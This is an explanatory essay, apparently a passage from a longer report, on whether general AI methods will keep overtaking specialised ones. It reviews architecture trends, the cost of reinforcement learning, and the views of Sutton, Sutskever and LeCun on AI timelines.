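Selection bias undermines claims about how often general methods win, but it does not affect the measured crossovers, because each compares two methods on the same task at several budgets. Less famous fields are a useful check on this bias. Particle physics followed Sutton's pattern once someone used enough compute, force fields so far have not, and results on tabular data depend on the size of the dataset. Rezaee proposes an experiment that would avoid selection bias by using artificial tasks whose structure the researchers know in advance. They would make that structure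 steadily more complex, give both models the same information and number of examples, and measure whether the specialised model's lead grows.

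## Will general methods keep winning? The arguments in forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI often treat two claims as one. The first is that general methods will keep overtaking specialised systems, and the second is that those methods will be backpropagation, reinforcement learning and the transformer. Sutton accepts the first claim but thinks today's language models will be overtaken. If someone invents a better general learner, his essay "The Bitter Lesson" will again look right, but trend lines drawn through current models will not have predicted when that learner would arrive.

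### How far the three algorithms have changed

Backpropagation has hardly changed, but developers have changed the optimiser, which turns the slopes from backpropagation into weight updates. Adam, the usual choice since the mid-2010s, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which Moonshot AI used in 2025 for its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update equally large in every direction. If a small weight matrix has slopes of 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Muon moves both equally, so the model still learns in directions where the slope is small. *MuonGS* (2026) compares two variants of Muon on a small language model and reports preliminary results in which the newer one had a lower prediction error at both training lengths tested.

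The transformer has changed more. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, shows that mixtures of experts have become standard among large models. In these models, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few for each token. The largest DeepSeek V4 model has 384 experts per layer. Each token passes through six that the router picks and one that all tokens share, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are used for each token. Every model with more than 40 billion parameters that Raschka lists from May to November 2026 is a mixture of experts.

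Developers have also worked to reduce the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the text's length. In Tencent's Hy4, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. For the millionth token of a text, the main attention calculation covers about 490 times fewer tokens than full attention would.

Recurrent layers have come back in a form that suits modern chips. State-space models such as Mamba (2023) keep a running summary $h$ of the text, as the old recurrent networks did, but update it with a linear formula. In the simplest version,

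$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

With $a = 0.5$ and inputs of 4, 0 and 8, the summary goes from 4 to 2 to 9. The last value is also a weighted sum of the inputs, 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 8. A computer can therefore calculate the summaries for a whole training text in parallel, which the nonlinear steps of older recurrent networks prevented. Mamba lets the network set $a$ according to the text, so it can keep one token for a long time and drop another immediately.

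The summary also stays the same size however long the text is, whereas attention needs the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 48 Mamba layers and 12 attention layers, stores 12 kibibytes per token. IBM's Granite 4.1 uses attention throughout and stores 256 kibibytes per token, although it has about an eighteenth of the parameters. A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail, which is a good reason for hybrids to keep some attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes hybrids as a research trend that many open models seemed to adopt at once, more than two years after Mamba first drew interest.

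These changes are refinements so far. All the models that Raschka lists from May to November still use attention and process tokens through a stack of layers. The hybrids have changed the most. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers that combine information between tokens use a linear method related to Mamba's, and the other 24 use the older kind of attention. By 2028 "transformer" may be a loose name for what developers train. That need not undermine forecasts that extrapolate compute, because developers have swapped these parts without changing the basic recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Raschka's list covers open models, however, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep most details of their designs secret.

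### The case for continuation

The case that general methods will keep winning has four premises: these methods have usually won before, compute will keep growing, reinforcement learning can extend to any task with a verifier, and AI systems will do more of the research.

General methods overtook specialised ones in most of the eight contests, but selection bias is the main reason to discount that record. The wins came where a field had a large archive of examples or fast, easily obtained feedback. For a new field, those two conditions are a better guide to whether general methods will win than the overall success rate.

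Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year and reach roughly $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It identified electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. But under Kaplan's scaling law, 100 times as much compute lowers the pretraining loss by only about 21%, and people disagree about how much such a reduction will improve models' abilities.

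Reinforcement learning has already spread from contest programming to mathematical proofs and interactive games, which is evidence that it can be extended to more fields. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), much of the effort since OpenAI's o3 has gone into new fields rather than into pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible. The case for extending it is strongest for tasks that a computer can score. OpenAI's proofs at the 2025 mathematics olympiad suggest that it can also work on other tasks, but the company has not explained how it rewarded the proofs.

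AI companies report that their models now write much of their code and run some of their experiments, though the companies mostly make these measurements themselves. The premise that AI can do AI research affects the other premises, because a system that can do research might find whatever the current methods lack. An essay on Econlib (2026) argues that scaling still depends on human insight into how to structure systems. Brent Buckner, a reader, replied that searching for better general algorithms does not contradict Sutton, and that the leading laboratories are trying to automate that search.

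### Finite text and hand-built environments

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, raised several objections in a late 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One was that developers would run out of text for pretraining. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. If parameters grow in proportion to text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, training on 20 times the text uses 400 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes a little over four years, until about 2028.

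The usual reply is that models can write their own training data. Rogers objects that such text still depends on people, but that objection applies when nobody checks the text. A verifier adds information that the model did not have, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Sutskever once hoped that self-play would turn compute into skill without any data. He now considers it too narrow and useful mainly for negotiation, conflict and strategy, although he sees a descendant of it in set-ups where one model looks for mistakes in another's work.

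Reinforcement learning requires human work of its own, because developers must choose each task and reward. Pretraining involves little such choice, because developers want to include nearly all the data. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that build new environments and add them to training. He suspects that these teams take inspiration from the public tests they want a new model to do well on.

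Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks that current models resemble the first. This would explain why a model can win contests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

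Sutton's warning does not cover environments, because they define tasks instead of telling a model how to do them. This does not help forecasters much, because if every field needs its own environments, progress depends on how fast people or models can build them. Even in programming contests, where test cases are unusually easy to get, NVIDIA's researchers found reliable ones for fewer than a fifth of their problems.

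Models can help build environments, as o1-ioi did when it wrote its own test inputs. Developers would need fewer environments if skill in one field carried over to others, but such transfer is a harder problem. OpenAI's results in contests for which it had not specifically trained a model show some transfer, but only to problems similar to those in the model's training.

The Econlib essay describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI systems remain uneven in skill as they grow. Scaling narrows the gaps between the things a system knows, but users keep encountering errors because their questions tend to fall in the large gaps. If one gap has length 1 and another has length 9, the average length is 5. But a question that lands at random falls in the longer gap 90% of the time, so the average gap a user encounters is 8.2. Better average scores may therefore overstate how reliable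 a system feels at work.

### Ord's estimate of the cost of reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, the US mathematics contest, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A graph for o3 showed a similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

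Ord combined these slopes with estimates that 1,000 times the test-time compute improves a model as much as 100 times the pretraining compute. Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold from each GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4.

| Gain | Reinforcement-learning compute | Test-time compute | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the step from o1 to o3 | 10 times | 3 times | – |
| 20% to 80% on AIME | 10,000 times | 100 times | – |
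| One GPT generation | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because each reward carries little information. A verdict of right or wrong on a whole answer carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

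The early gains were still cheap because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that one more cheap jump might remain. After that, progress would have to come mostly from longer and more expensive answers, and Ord concludes in his summary that this "lengthens timelines".

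In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the graphs' horizontal axes and the graphs contain few points. In another, much smaller experiment, one training method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its budget.

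The cost of long answers falls quickly too. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind this trend.

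Ord's exact ratio is therefore weak evidence, though his general warning is stronger. Progress continued in the year after he wrote, with general models doing much better on programming contests and ARC-AGI puzzles. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, better pretraining or longer answers, so they can't use the scores to test his account of the cause.

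Sutskever expects a learned value function to make training faster, because a model that abandons a bad approach after 1,000 steps could learn immediately that choosing it was a mistake. He does not think it would make anything possible that was impossible before.

### Learning on the job

In Patel's interview *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton objected that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. A system that really predicted the world would change when events proved it wrong, but a language model's parameters stay the same after release, whatever its users tell it. Sutton also said that language models lack a goal about the outside world, and that without one nothing defines which action is right.

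Patel proposed that AI could start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have combined human knowledge with scalable methods, but in practice they became attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who had started without it. AlphaGo fits his account, since AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. But a language model that started from random output, as a Go program can, would almost never earn a reward, so Sutton's alternative needs another way to get past that early stage.

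Sutton points to infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could reason out every step of hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but considers imitation a small layer on top of trial and error. In his written reply, Patel argues that imitation and trial and error are continuous with each other, and that a model of how people behave can make it easier to learn how the world behaves. He suggests that training a model briefly while it is in use might eventually replicate continual learning. The ARC-AGI systems of 2024 did something similar on a small scale when they trained on each puzzle's own examples.

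Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines the design, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. All the agent's parts keep learning, and each weight has its own learned step size. The agent also continually creates new abstractions from its experience.

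The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a network with one weight learns to double its input and then trains on examples of tripling, the weight moves from 2 to 3 and the network can no longer double. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units. The published evidence concerns a related problem. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary networks trained on a long series of image tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, while networks with the resets kept it. This does not yet show that the resets let a network keep its old skills.

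Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence. According to NUS News, he also acknowledges that most existing reinforcement-learning algorithms can't learn continually either. His programme bets on a general method, so its success would support his essay while ending the dominance of language models.

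### World models and specialisation

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that predicting the next token is the wrong foundation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, of which he is an author, argues that errors pile up as the output grows. If each token has a probability $e$ of going wrong, the chance that $n$ tokens are all correct is

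$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one error per 10,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct, and one of 100,000 tokens has almost no chance. This calculation assumes that no error can be repaired. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, the chance for 100,000 tokens returns to about 90%. Models trained through reinforcement learning do correct themselves, and NVIDIA's programs for the informatics olympiad came from reasoning of up to 255,000 tokens. The argument is therefore weak as a proof that language models must fail, though it explains why long tasks are hard.

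LeCun's alternative keeps backpropagation and learning from unlabelled data but changes what the network predicts. In a video of a tree in the wind, the exact movement of every leaf is unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. His joint embedding predictive architecture turns the scene into a compact list of numbers and predicts the list for a later or hidden part, so the network can ignore the leaves' exact movements. A system could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best. MuZero planned this way in board games, and Meta's DINOv3 learned to recognise images by matching internal descriptions instead of pixels. Neither shows that the approach can match language models at general reasoning. If LeCun is right, the winning system will still use a general method.

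The paper claims more broadly that specialisation helps in any case. A system with limited capacity that trains on unrelated tasks has less capacity for each one, and the tasks can require conflicting changes to its parameters. The paper regards the use of mixtures of experts as an admission of this, since each token uses only part of the network. However, experts need not correspond to subjects. Mistral AI's researchers found no obvious division by topic among the experts in their 2024 model Mixtral.

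The results in finance, medicine and programming suggest that breadth has often reduced performance less than the argument implies, although specialising still helped at a fixed size. Sutskever also expects companies to specialise, because each will use a great deal of compute and experience to become good at one kind of work, and competitors won't want to repeat the effort. If he is right, a general method would produce many specialised systems.

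### Algorithms that machines discover

Some AI systems now write the specialised structure themselves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the next round starts from the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. When the new method is applied repeatedly to multiply matrices with 1,024 rows, the saving grows to about 10%. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and sped up a calculation enough to shorten Gemini's training by 1%.

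The scheduling rule is short, readable code for one purpose, as a human specialist might have written. In a count of general and specialised systems, it would be counted as specialised, although a general method produced it. A general method may also come to write specialised chess code, because Stockfish's developers could use test games to evaluate a language model's proposals, as they now do with people's.

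Machines can also discover learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a second network to produce training targets for game-playing agents from the agents' outputs and rewards. They used backpropagation to adjust this network so that the agents would earn more reward. The rule it learned on 57 Atari games beat MuZero and other human-designed methods on those games, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it.

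People chose the games and designed the search, and backpropagation made the discovery possible, so this is a case of today's algorithms improving one another. Both systems also needed an automatic score. This kind of discovery could speed up research on efficient code or training rules, but it helps less with problems where nobody can measure success quickly, such as Sutskever's problem of why models generalise worse than people.

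### What the answer does to timelines

Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that recent rates of progress will continue for the next few years. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's 2025 paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. If a model can do 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 172-hour tasks (about a month of work) by the end of 2028, and a four-month doubling time gives 1,024-hour tasks (about six months). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relied partly on this trend for a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates.

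Sutskever told Patel in late 2025 that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. His main evidence is human learning. Evolution may have given people built-in structure for vision and movement, which would help explain how a teenager learns to drive in about 10 hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better general learning method, which AI researchers have yet to find. He allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

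Such a discovery is hard to predict from trends. Sutskever noted that AlexNet ran on two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel countered that the transformer became dominant only after people had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. Both can be true if a small team finds the idea and a company with a great deal of compute turns it into a leading system.

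A forecast depends heavily on the probability that human-level AI requires no new idea. Suppose a forecaster puts this probability at 40%, and thinks human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if no new idea is needed and a 15% chance if one is. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 37%. Raising the 40% to 70% increases the overall chance to about 54%, without changing any of the trends the forecast assumes.

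Only some of these people have given dates, so most of the expectations below are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Expected by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of METR's trend | Models complete software projects that take people one to six months | Task lengths level off while compute keeps growing |
| Ord | Gains come mainly from longer, more expensive answers | More reinforcement learning brings large gains without longer answers |
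| Sutskever | Companies earn large revenues from similar models, none of which learns like a person | A model built with current methods learns an unfamiliar job without special environments |
| Sutton | Agents that learn from experience begin to outperform language models | Language models keep learning after release without losing old skills |
| LeCun | Systems that predict compact descriptions lead in robotics and physical planning | Models that predict tokens handle long physical tasks reliably |

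Higher benchmark scores alone would not show which of these views is right, because Sutskever already accepts that models do very well on hard tests. LeCun and his co-authors propose measuring progress by how quickly a model learns something new, which would be more informative. A useful experiment would give a language model and a person the same few weeks in a job for which no developer had built a training environment, and compare how much each improved.
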